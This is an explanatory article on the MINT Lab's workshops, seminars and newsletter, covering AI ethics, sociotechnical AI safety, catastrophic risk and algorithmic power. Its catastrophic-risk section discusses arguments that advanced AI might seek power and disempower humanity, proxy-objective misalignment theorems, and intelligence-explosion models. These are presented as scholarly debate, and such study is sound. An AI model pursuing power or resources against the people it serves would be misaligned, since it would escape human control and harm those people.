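# Workshops and Reading Groups of Seth Lazar's MINT Lab

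## The lab, its regular meetings and its effort to build a field

The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab, or MINT Lab, is a research group that studies moral and political questions about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar launched it at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra in April 2022, and it is now part of the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University. Most of its members are philosophers, but it also includes computer scientists and a few lawyers. The lab has organised or co-organised workshops, a doctoral colloquium, research retreats and a seminar, in Australia and abroad. Several of these meetings were also meant to turn a scattered set of philosophers interested in computing into a field.

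Lazar worked on the ethics of war before he turned to AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an Oxford doctorate on war and the book *Sparing Civilians* (2016). From 2018 to 2021 it has him leading Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU project on the morality, law and politics of data and AI. In April 2022 he started an Australian Research Council fellowship, worth about A$1 million, to study how states and companies use AI to exercise power. The lab opened the same month. Jamie Susskind, a London lawyer and author, gave the launch lecture on 26 April to an audience of 90, according to the ANU School of Philosophy's *Jamie Susskind Lecture* (2022).

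The MINT Lab's website lists 23 team members and 34 affiliates. Sixteen of the 23 have philosophy among their disciplines. The other seven include four computer scientists, a legal scholar and a research engineer, Secil Yanik Guyot, whose background is in cybernetics and data science. The affiliates include the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and the law scholars Noam Kolt and Kimberlee Weatherall. Ten of the 23 team members are visiting students or fellows, so the team changes quickly.

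The lab calls its field normative philosophy of computing. The organisers of a 2023 meeting at Oxford defined it, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *PAIS Colloquium Programme*, as work that applies the methods of analytic philosophy to normative questions (questions about what ought to be done) that computing raises. They wanted such work to be based on technical and empirical knowledge, and to advance philosophy while staying understandable to people in other fields. One such question is whether a loan applicant has a right to an explanation when a bank's software turns them down. A paper by Karlan and Kugelberg on the lab's publication list challenges the common view that people have such a right. Lazar has argued that political legitimacy creates democratic duties of explanation. The two positions may be compatible, since an institution could owe the public an account of how it decides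 without owing one to each applicant.

The move to Johns Hopkins is harder to date than the launch. The MINT Lab dates it to January 2025 in its news log. But Lazar lists the ANU professorship as running from 2020 to 2026, describes the Johns Hopkins post as "Incoming Professor" from 2026, and notes that one grant will start only on arrival there. In *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, a message to an ANU mailing list, Pearson (2026) announced a talk by Lazar on the lab's experiments with language models. Nicholas Southwood, a colleague, added that the evening would also be a farewell, because Lazar would be leaving "very soon" after 15 years. Most likely, January 2025 marks the appointment or its announcement, and Lazar left Canberra after June 2026. If so, the lab was still working largely from ANU when it held the workshops and colloquia of 2022 to 2025.

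### The seminar, the newsletter and the missing reading group

The lab's regular meeting is a seminar in which members and guests present their research on a wide range of subjects. At one session, the philosopher Robert Long presented a paper written with Jacqueline Harding, a lab affiliate. The paper argued that AI systems might become conscious in the near term and that their welfare therefore needs attention now. At another, Harriet Farlow and Tania Sadhani presented a framework for estimating how likely AI incidents are, which they had developed with the firm Mileva Security Labs, the MINT Lab and the University of New South Wales.

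The best documented session is one that Jen Semler, then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, gave on 14 November, almost certainly in 2024. The MINT Lab's *MINT Seminar Nov 14* gives the full abstract. A common objection to armies deploying autonomous weapons, or courts replacing judges with algorithms, is that AI systems are not moral agents. Semler asked why that matters if the systems decide accurately and reliably. In response, Semler distinguished moral actions, which only moral agents can perform, from moral behaviour, which may look the same from outside. When a machine makes a decision that should have been a moral action, the result is moral behaviour at best. Semler held that people have reasons, only some of them about consequences, to keep certain decisions within the domain of moral action, and that these reasons hold both for whoever decides and for whoever bears the result. Semler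 concluded that delegating such decisions is wrong even when the machine gets them right, and that the absence of moral action helps explain why it is so hard to say who is responsible afterwards.

Much depends on how serious this wrong is. A civilian whose life depends on a targeting decision obviously benefits from a more accurate decision-maker, and a defender of autonomous weapons can accept Semler's distinction but deny that it matters more than saving lives. Semler's thesis covers only "certain decisions", which leaves room for a trade-off without settling how to make it.

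No reading list or schedule for a MINT Lab reading group is public. The menu of the site where the lab now publishes has pages for events, newsletters and Lazar's teaching, but none for a reading group. The teaching record in his CV includes graduate seminars from before the lab existed, among them one on the philosophy of AI in 2019 with 16 students, but no lab reading group. Members may well read together, as most research groups do.

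The lab publishes a monthly newsletter about other people's work, *Philosophy of Computing*, which Lazar leads with help from Cameron Pattison, a doctoral student in the lab. Its companion website, the MINT Lab's *Philosophy of Computing Archive* (2025), keeps calls for papers, conferences and job advertisements from past issues, and lists recent papers with a sentence or two on each. The July 2025 selection included a paper by Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that defines AI safety as any effort to prevent harm from AI systems, and opposes narrower definitions that tie it to catastrophe. For a young philosopher with no colleague in the area, a list of open jobs and deadlines may be more useful than another seminar, though there are no public figures on readership.

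### The Oxford colloquium

Before the newsletter, Lazar devised and directed the PAIS network (Philosophy, AI and Society), a consortium he led from 2021 to 2023. It linked ANU's School of Philosophy with centres at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and Toronto. According to the MINT Lab's *PAIS Workshop Stanford*, the network aimed to foster philosophical research that would help people design and regulate AI to promote human flourishing, social justice and stable democracy. The network met at Harvard in July 2022 and at Stanford in January 2023. According to Stone's *PAIS Workshop*, people could attend the Stanford workshop by application and invitation only, and papers from early-career researchers were especially welcome.

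The network's doctoral colloquium, held at Corpus Christi College, Oxford, on 6 and 7 March 2023, took that emphasis further by giving the whole programme to students. The MINT Lab and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI led it jointly. Six doctoral students each had a 90-minute session with a faculty respondent. The first day closed with a roundtable on the prospects of the field, and the second with one-on-one mentoring between speakers and their respondents. In the Institute's *PAIS Doctoral Colloquium Overview* (2023), Kyle Van Oosterum, an Oxford doctoral student, reports that Lazar opened by explaining that the aim was to build a community of scholars as well as to give feedback on talks.

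Three of the papers dealt with friendship and communication. Austen McDougal of Stanford argued that automatic birthday reminders have devalued considerateness, because remembering a birthday used to show, in part, that a friend had thought of it unprompted, and that sending longer messages does not repair the loss. Ruby Hornsby of Leeds proposed that a person who befriends a robot is having an imaginary friendship, one that takes less imagination than befriending a stuffed toy because the robot performs affection so well. A. G. Holdier of Arkansas discussed context collapse, which happens when words meant for one audience reach another. Earlier theorists had sorted cases by whether the speaker wanted this to happen. Holdier also sorted them by whether a person caused it or an algorithm did so beyond any individual's control, which gave four types.

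Yuhan Fu of Sheffield used AI as a test case for moral psychology. Fu thought that comparing humans with an emotionless machine can show that human moral thinking involves emotion, but that this does not mean moral principles rest on emotion. Fu also thought AI could help people correct the biases that emotion brings into moral judgement. Semler gave the last paper, on types of artificial moral agency, and Lazar responded.

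Cameron McCulloch of Michigan gave the paper that best shows the field's analytic method in practice. It borrows its structure from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that if people start from a just distribution of goods and every later step is legitimate, the resulting distribution is also just, however unequal. McCulloch asked the parallel question about information. If a company acquires data justly, for example with its customers' informed consent, are there any inferences it may not use a machine learning algorithm to draw from that data?

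Most people feel that some inferences about other people are wrong to make. Van Oosterum's account gives the example of pregnancy. An acquaintance may guess that a woman is pregnant, but it seems wrong for the retailer Target to work it out. McCulloch claimed that this conviction is surprisingly hard to defend. A defence must be morally non-arbitrary, meaning that it identifies a morally relevant difference between permitted and forbidden inferences. It must also be practically tenable, meaning that someone could live by it. McCulloch tried five defences and argued that each one failed.

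A simple example, which is not McCulloch's own, shows how the two conditions conflict. A rule against inferring anything a customer has not disclosed has a clear rationale in the customer's control over personal information. But it would forbid a shop from guessing that someone who buys nappies has a baby, and hardly any business could obey it. A rule that forbids only machines from drawing such conclusions would be easier to follow, but its defenders would have to explain why a shop assistant who draws the same conclusion from the same purchases has done nothing wrong. They could point to scale, since a retailer can profile millions of people and an assistant cannot. That looks like a morally relevant difference, though it is hard to say how many customers a retailer must profile before a harmless inference becomes wrong.

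The argument does not prove that every inference from justly acquired data is legitimate, because a sixth defence might succeed where the five fail. The comparison with Nozick is also open to challenge. His legitimate steps are chiefly voluntary transfers, such as gifts and sales, in which the owner agrees to part with something, whereas an inference requires no agreement from the person it concerns. A critic could say that the inference is itself the suspect step, or that customers who consent to the collection of data consent only to some uses of it. In either case, the critic would have to explain which inferences fall outside the consent, which is close to the question McCulloch began with. Van Oosterum reported that the talk left its audience puzzled about the supposed moral differences.

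Semler is the clearest example of a colloquium speaker who stayed connected to the lab. The Oxford paper distinguished two senses of "moral agent": a simple moral agent is a source of moral action, while a complex one is also morally responsible. Semler argued that people who want to keep AI out of some role should first say which sort of agency the role requires. While still a doctoral student, Semler became a research affiliate, according to the MINT Lab's *Jen Semler*, and then gave the November seminar on delegation. In 2025 Semler published an article arguing that moral agency does not require consciousness. After the doctorate Semler became a postdoc at Cornell, according to the Oxford BioXPhi Lab's *Jen Semler*, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute now describes Semler as a lecturer at Birkbeck, University of London.

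The order of events fits the organisers' hopes but does not show that the colloquium caused what followed. Semler was already working on artificial moral agency in March 2023. Semler and Lazar were also both affiliated with the Oxford institute that co-hosted the meeting, Lazar as an honorary fellow, so they could easily have met some other way. The colloquium did devote 90 minutes to Semler's work, with Lazar as the respondent.

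### Kioloa and Yale

After 2023 the PAIS name no longer appears in the lab's list of events, and workshops are titled "normative philosophy of computing" instead. The Institute for Ethics in AI and the Freie Universität Berlin had already sponsored an Oxford-Berlin colloquium under that title on 8 and 9 December 2023, again for early-career scholars. Michael Barnes of the MINT Lab spoke there, according to the lab's *Conference Presentation* (2023). His paper, written with Megan Hyska of Northwestern University, criticised how social media companies police "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". The colloquium shows that others were taking up the idea without Lazar as organiser, but it is only modest evidence of spread because the Oxford institute had helped run the March colloquium.

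Hyska spoke at the lab's own workshop at Kioloa, ANU's coastal campus in New South Wales. The lab co-hosted it with ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Lazar's *Normative Philosophy of Computing workshop at Kioloa* lists the other speakers as Jeffrey Howard, Rachel Sterken and Eliot Michaelson (who gave a joint paper), Jenny Judge, Sina Fazelpour, Sarita Rosenstock, Luise Mueller and Raphaël Millière. Fazelpour and Mueller are on the lab's current list of affiliates, and Judge is among its alumni. The titles of the papers are not public.

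The workshop took place in 2024. The lab's event list dates it to June of that year, and Lazar's CV lists it among the 2024 workshops. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave Lazar US$50,000 through its AI2050 programme to build up the field, an award Lazar dates to 2023. According to the MINT Lab's *Schmidt Sciences AI 2050 Normative Philosophy of Computing Grant*, the money is to support workshops "such as this year's" at Kioloa, which seems to place the workshop in 2023 as well. But the lab may have posted that notice some months after the award. Lazar lists no Kioloa workshop for 2023, and the notice appears in the lab's funding news close to an item about a grant due to start in April 2024. Lazar also convened a workshop on political philosophy and AI at Kioloa in 2024.

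The same AI2050 programme and Yale's Oscar M. Ruebhausen Fund sponsored a larger workshop at Yale Law School on 27 and 28 September 2024, which Lazar organised with Scott Shapiro and Ketan Ramakrishnan of the law school. The announcement, *MINT-Yale Law School Workshop on Normative Philosophy of Computing* (Stone, 2024), gave two aims, which were to bring together the best philosophical work on normative questions about computing and to identify and connect early-career scholars. The scope was wider than at Oxford. The organisers gave priority to moral, legal and political philosophy, explicitly including AI safety, but also welcomed work on knowledge, language and aesthetics, and normative approaches to science and mind.

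Access had also widened since the 2023 Stanford workshop, which required an application and an invitation. PhilEvents' listing, *MINT-Yale Law School Workshop on Normative Philosophy of Computing* (2024), had an open registration link. Neither the listing nor Stone's announcement includes any speakers or paper titles, so neither shows whether the early-career scholars the organisers hoped to find were on the programme or in the audience.

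### An annual conference and volume

The effort took a more permanent form on 27 October 2026, when Weinberg (2026), in *New*, announced *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with an annual conference in Washington, DC. Lazar is executive editor. Howard, of University College London, and Sterken, of the University of Hong Kong, who both spoke at Kioloa, are associate editors, and Ned Howells-Whitaker, a research fellow in the lab, is assistant editor. The first call for submissions is open, and the Cosmos Institute is running a manuscript competition alongside it with a US$10,000 prize.

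The format has a precedent in Lazar's own work. In 2022 he gave a paper on legitimacy, authority and explanation at the *Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* conference, and a chapter with a very similar title appeared in that series in 2024. A new series of this kind gives authors a respected place to publish, which a workshop at Kioloa or Yale could not do by itself. A paper in a recognised philosophy series is also likely to count for more in hiring and promotion than a talk at an invited meeting.

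In making the case for the series, Lazar told Weinberg that philosophers are less involved in public discussion of AI than they should be. One reason is that the philosophy of AI and computing, apart from some work in logic and the philosophy of mind, has often been marginal within the discipline. It stayed marginal partly because so many people in the field had to work things out alone, "without a real community around them." Lazar said a conference also matters because AI systems can now produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper at the first attempt, and the editors think philosophical progress involves more than piling up true claims. The editors are also encouraging everyone who submits to post the draft on a public preprint server, to reach readers outside philosophy.

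Lazar offered no figures for this diagnosis, and he was launching the remedy himself. His view has been consistent, though, since he had opened the Oxford colloquium with the same aim more than three years earlier. By October 2026 the lab had helped organise at least five meetings under the PAIS or normative philosophy of computing banner, and there was also a monthly newsletter. Lazar evidently thought more was needed. The meetings may have helped to staff the new series, since both associate editors had spoken at Kioloa, but Sterken also had another connection to Lazar, who held a visiting professorship at the University of Hong Kong in 2024 and 2025.

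## The Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety and the debate on catastrophic risk

The lab's meetings on AI safety grew out of a dispute about what that field should study. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and planned an international summit. Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that the technical agenda then shaping research priorities was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the present or future dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes this as placing the risks of a technical system in the context of the social and technical systems around it. For example, a hiring program that follows its instructions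 perfectly still does harm if the employer's instructions are discriminatory.

Lazar organised a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 with Anne Newman and Vanessa Parli. The lab co-hosted it with Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, the organisers wanted to keep AI safety from narrowing to technical methods just as public attention to it was surging. They invited both AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI (FATE). *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records the talks and the objections to them.

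Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA opened with a talk about the AI safety community, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed argued that shared beliefs had helped the community grow. Its online forums record what members know, forecasts of AI progress draw in recruits, and prizes attract outsiders. Ahmed thought FATE researchers could learn from this. Valenzuela and Harding also saw a drawback, since a community whose members think alike may shut out everyone else.

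Several speakers disagreed about what AI should be aligned with. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said that alignment researchers wrongly assume a single set of human desires and needs. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed aligning systems with the norms of the community they work in, and suggested training them on stories because stories show norms in action. The audience asked who in a community gets to decide its norms, and Riedl acknowledged that there was no technical solution yet for including minorities.

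The same difficulty affects the choice of risks to study. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that power shapes even what counts as a risk, and that people in the Global South supply cheap labour for AI but seldom take part in assessing it. Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, recommended a method from safety engineering that starts with a list of possible losses and works back to the actions that could cause them. The method works only if the people making the list already know which losses matter.

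### Leaving people out of the objective

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT offered a mathematical reason to worry about what such lists leave out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) had studied a robot working for a person who cares about several features of the world but can name only some of them. The named features serve as a proxy for what the person wants. The features compete for limited resources, so the robot can raise the proxy's value by taking resources from a feature that the proxy omits. They proved, as their first theorem, that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at the lowest value it can take.

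One of their examples is a platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If its recommendation system optimises only the first two, total value rises for a while and then falls steeply. Optimising a different pair only delays the fall.

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics but had each feature represent something that one person cares about. In this version, a system that ignores someone takes resources from them to serve everyone else.

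Suppose, for example, that a system divides 12 units of some good among three people, and each person's welfare is the square root of their share, so each extra unit helps a person less than the one before. An equal split gives everyone 4 units, for a total welfare of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the system counts only the first two people's welfare, it gives them 6 units each and the third person nothing. The first two gain about 0.45 each, but the third loses 2, so total welfare falls to about 4.9.

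Valenzuela and Harding describe a stronger result, in which optimising the proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes under "mild assumptions". Outcomes in the example do not get arbitrarily bad, because nobody's share can fall below zero. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell requires that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Suppose the system can also run up debts in the third person's name, and each unit of debt lowers welfare by one. A debt of 12 gives the other two people 12 units each and brings total welfare to about −5, and larger debts lower it without limit.

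The theorem also has a condition about trade-offs: the possible states that reach any given level of welfare must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help meet this condition. If welfare were just the number of units, every split of the 12 would give a total of 12, and ignoring the third person would not lower overall welfare. That person would still end up with nothing, however, so Hadfield-Menell's case for inclusion does not depend on the theorem.

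Some of the audience doubted that the formal details fit real systems, especially the assumption that the features are independent. If all three people breathe the same air, a system that cleans it for two of them also helps the third. This is a good objection, but such shared benefits protect excluded people only where their interests overlap with those of the people who count. They don't protect a warehouse worker whose rest breaks slow down other people's deliveries.

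Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. A designer could forbid the robot to change any omitted feature, but that is hard when nobody can list them all. People could also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the features that matter most to them then. Welfare then rises if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. For public participation, this suggests that a single consultation is not enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a less gloomy view of proxies in general: any error in the objective, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy, but not every proxy is catastrophic, and the most natural ones may serve people well.

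### Asking the public for rules

Researchers from two AI companies presented projects that try to involve more people in adjusting a language model after its main training. This adjustment is usually done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the first model is trained further to produce answers like those. The result depends heavily on who makes the comparisons.

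Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, a method that uses focus groups instead of online workers who rate AI answers individually. Researchers choose sample answers, the focus groups discuss them in person, the researchers turn the discussions into rules, and experts in fields such as human rights review the result. The participants came from four communities that the researchers considered marginalised in the United States: women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those written by developers, and participants said the process made them feel empowered.

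The audience asked whether STELA's process made the rules legitimate, since a leading AI developer had run the study and its researchers had written the rules, not the participants. They also asked whether the white working class should have been a category too. Marchal and Gabriel acknowledged the concern about private companies leading democratic projects at all. Feeling empowered is also weak evidence of having power, since none of STELA's four steps requires a company to use the rules.

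Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented Collective Constitutional AI, which the company developed with the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic's existing method replaced human raters with a language model that ranked answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's researchers had written the earlier constitutions themselves, but for this one a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules and proposed new ones. The researchers kept the rules with enough agreement, then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the public version showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

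If a rule needs an 80 per cent consensus, it can pass even when a group that makes up 10 per cent of the sample unanimously opposes it. Audience members raised this concern, and one suggested that consensus might reinforce the model's "liberal bias", a criticism Ganguli welcomed. They also asked whether people who disagree should get different models, and how the method would work in other countries and languages. Nathan Lambert of AI2, a research institute, questioned RLHF itself, which relies on the assumptions that preferences stay stable over time and that researchers can add them up across people. Many participants felt that RLHF comes too late in a model's development.

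Both teams ran their experiments in 2023 and already had results when they came to Stanford. Anthropic's later constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a very different document. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes an 84-page text that explains the reasons for Claude's intended values and names Claude as its main audience. The announcement, reposted by Zac and Drake as *Claude's new constitution*, calls the constitution a crucial part of training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

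The advice also came from a different source, as ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that "various external experts" helped, from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Experts may catch a confused principle that a public vote would let through, but they do not represent the public. In The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026), Jill Lepore saw the document as a "striking transfer of public responsibility" from constitutional government to private firms, a view that extends the Stanford audience's complaint about STELA. According to the MINT Lab, visiting student Lorenzo Manuali analysed the constitution's normative foundations and implications in the lab's newsletter the same month.

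### The colloquium on catastrophic risk

Four months after the Stanford workshop, on 12 March 2024, the lab held a one-day colloquium at ANU on catastrophic AI risk. The programme, MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, began from an apparent contradiction. In 2023 researchers and executives from almost all the major AI companies had warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, yet by 2024 every major company was trying to build artificial general intelligence. ANU's *Colloquium on AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2024) adds the question of how to weigh such risks against more predictable near-term ones.

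Lazar argued for dealing with the risks of existing systems and their incremental improvements before those that depend on a major scientific breakthrough. His reason was that people need to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost; he did not claim that the nearer risks have higher stakes. For risks that depend on a breakthrough, he recommended resilient institutions and research communities that can adapt as knowledge grows. An attendee's blog post, *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records that he counted cyberattacks and new chemical and biological weapons among the feasible catastrophic risks. Asked what the Australian government should do about its trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 50 agencies, Lazar suggested appointing a chief AI officer to oversee it and funding an AI safety institute.

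Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, examined the best-known argument for catastrophic risk, that advanced AI would seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain it through instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants and buy computers. If a very capable system sought resources on a large scale, it might come into conflict with people and win. Kirk-Giannini accepted that recent philosophical work had challenged the argument's foundations, but concluded that there was still "cause for serious concern". The joint paper calls the question unsettled, which is consistent with his conclusion because even a modest chance of catastrophe is serious.

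David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, an affiliate of the lab, later challenged the inference that AI systems would seek power dangerously because power is useful for achieving their goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument therefore has to show that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical treatment establishes this.

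Thorstad argues, in part, that language models understand moral limits. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against crude scenarios in which a machine takes its instructions literally. But the model was only answering a question, and a system that can describe the right action may still fail to take it when it has a task to finish.

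### Testing the doubts about runaway growth

Thorstad's own talk at the colloquium was about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves would soon become vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects mainly to the speed of growth the hypothesis requires. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but it has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

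Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt. First, such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling transistor counts at a steady rate only by spending far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Third, bottlenecks limit progress. If nine hours of a ten-hour job are eliminated and the last hour cannot be shortened, the job becomes only ten times faster. Fourth, energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. Fifth, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

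The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for rapid growth using a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replied that one comparison from the earliest days of computing cannot show that growth would continue through many rounds of improvement. Bales and colleagues agreed that the thesis needs more evidence, but noted that it only has to hold long enough to produce systems far beyond human level. They also raised the more basic problem that if people can rank levels of intelligence but not measure them, it makes no sense to say that one is 10 per cent higher than another.

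A standard equation from growth economics shows that an explosion is possible even if ideas become harder to find. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives it as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the level of technology and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort increases progress. If AI systems do the research, E grows along with A. Substituting A for E gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β), which keeps rising whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the hypothesis already build diminishing returns into their models, so the dispute is about whether λ is larger than β.

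In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought Research answered the sceptics by defending the strong growth assumptions with evidence from machine learning. They also set out a weaker version of the hypothesis that they thought nearly as worrying and easier to support. Readers of an online summary questioned the details. After one correction, the 90 per cent interval that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cited for the ratio of λ to β in one area of software ran from 0.82 to 2.42. Growth accelerates only if the ratio is above 1, so the estimate leaves open whether growth would accelerate. Another reader doubted that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would do a thousand times the work, since they would share its blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can retrain and work on different tasks, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker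 candidates.

By late 2026 the first part of the process was under way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates, and AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. This makes the hypothesis look less extraordinary than it did in 2024. It does not show that the loop could sustain itself without more computers or staff, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also holds in part, because making AI more efficient speeds up only the tasks it can already do. But AI is also learning to do more of the tasks. If it took over half of the remaining hour in the ten-hour job, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

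Physical limits give strong reason to doubt a strict singularity, meaning infinite progress in a finite time, but much less reason to doubt growth fast enough to be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two conditions for a singularity when each generation of AI builds the next. The total gains must be unlimited, and the generations must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Generations of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would all fit into two years. If every generation took at least a month, there could be no singularity, however large the gains. But a system that doubled its abilities every month would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year.

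The evidence from 2026 also complicates Lazar's order of priorities. If automated AI research develops through ordinary improvements to existing models, without a breakthrough, it belongs among the risks he wanted to deal with first.

### What counts as AI safety

Jacqueline Harding, who co-wrote the Stanford report, and Kirk-Giannini later defended a broad definition of AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which the lab's newsletter archive lists. They argue that bias, misinformation and privacy belong to the field as fully as the control of advanced systems does, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. The Stanford workshop had tried to bridge the division between these two sets of concerns, but no record shows that the paper came out of either meeting.

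Their definition would settle the dispute over who can use the word "safety". But to choose between reducing a bias that harms people now and preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, a funder with one grant to give would still need estimates of how likely and how bad each harm is. The speakers in Canberra disagreed about those estimates.

The lab continued to use the sociotechnical label. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reported after the Stanford workshop that Lazar and other participants were planning more events. The lab lists an international workshop at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024 and a private research retreat at Kioloa in May 2025. It also received US$480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund for research on sociotechnical AI safety. The research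 is meant to combine several disciplines with technical work on the direct risks of AI systems that operate without immediate human supervision.

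## Workshops on AI agents, power and democracy

Some of the lab's meetings were about how AI systems might go wrong, and others were about who gains power when the systems work as intended. One of the latter, a workshop on political philosophy and AI, took place on 25 and 26 June 2024. According to PhilEvents' *Workshop on Political Philosophy and AI*, ANU and Delft University of Technology organised it and the Humane AI Network sponsored it. Lazar (2024), in *Political Philosophy and AI workshop*, announced that Jonne Maas, a doctoral student, represented this European Union project. PhilEvents gives the location as Canberra, while Lazar gives it as Kioloa. The Canberra address may be that of ANU's philosophy department.

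The organisers thought that analytic philosophers had begun with the ethics of AI and had only recently recognised how political the subject is. They invited papers on topics such as the economic effects of automation, the legitimacy of government by algorithm, and who decides what people see online. The lab's news log also lists a tutorial on language model agents that month at FAccT, a leading conference for FATE research. These agents use a language model to take actions, such as booking a flight, as well as to produce text. No list of the June workshop's speakers is public, so Lazar's writing is the best guide to how the lab approached these questions.

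### Why algorithmic power needs justifying

In 2023 Lazar gave a Tanner Lecture at Stanford about the power that software gives to the people who run it. The written version, *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. It examines algorithmic intermediaries, Lazar's term for the systems through which people now talk, trade and find information, such as social networks, shopping sites and chatbots. For example, a shopping site has power over a small seller because a change in the site's search rankings can ruin the seller's business.

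Lazar thinks this power differs from the power of law. People can break a law and risk the penalty, but an intermediary can make an act impossible. When some users of Meta's virtual world, Horizons, groped other people's avatars, Meta could have banned groping and punished offenders. Instead, it put a boundary around each avatar that nobody can cross.

He also thinks such power combines wide reach with control by one person, two features that used to be separate. Language and social norms shape everyone's life, but no one person controls them. A scheming go-between such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* controls what passes between people, but only between a few of them. A large platform can adjust what each of billions of people sees, and a single executive can change how it does so.

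Lazar appeals to three values to explain why this calls for justification. Suppose A has power over B, C and D. They all risk wrongful interference by A, which reduces their liberty. A stands above them, which is at odds with their equality. And if A sets the terms on which they live together, they are not governing themselves. All three problems remain even if A is kind and makes good decisions, so a company can't justify its power just by showing that its users benefit.

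Lazar proposes three tests for this power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. He does not call for abolishing it, because people gain too much from these systems to give them up and somebody has to stop users from abusing one another. In his view, Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, does well on the first two tests because its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures are careful. It fails the third because Facebook created it unilaterally, and Lazar holds that the authority to govern must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures.

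He applies the same tests to chatbots. When a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, it is governing the people who make those requests. Even if every refusal is sensible, that justifies only what the company uses its power for.

Lazar supports the third test with a thought experiment about a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there has a duty to obey the law, because nobody is able to disobey. Many theories of political authority are about the right to coerce people or the duty to obey, so they give no grounds for objecting to the city. But it is reasonable to ask what gave the designers the right to decide what everyone can do.

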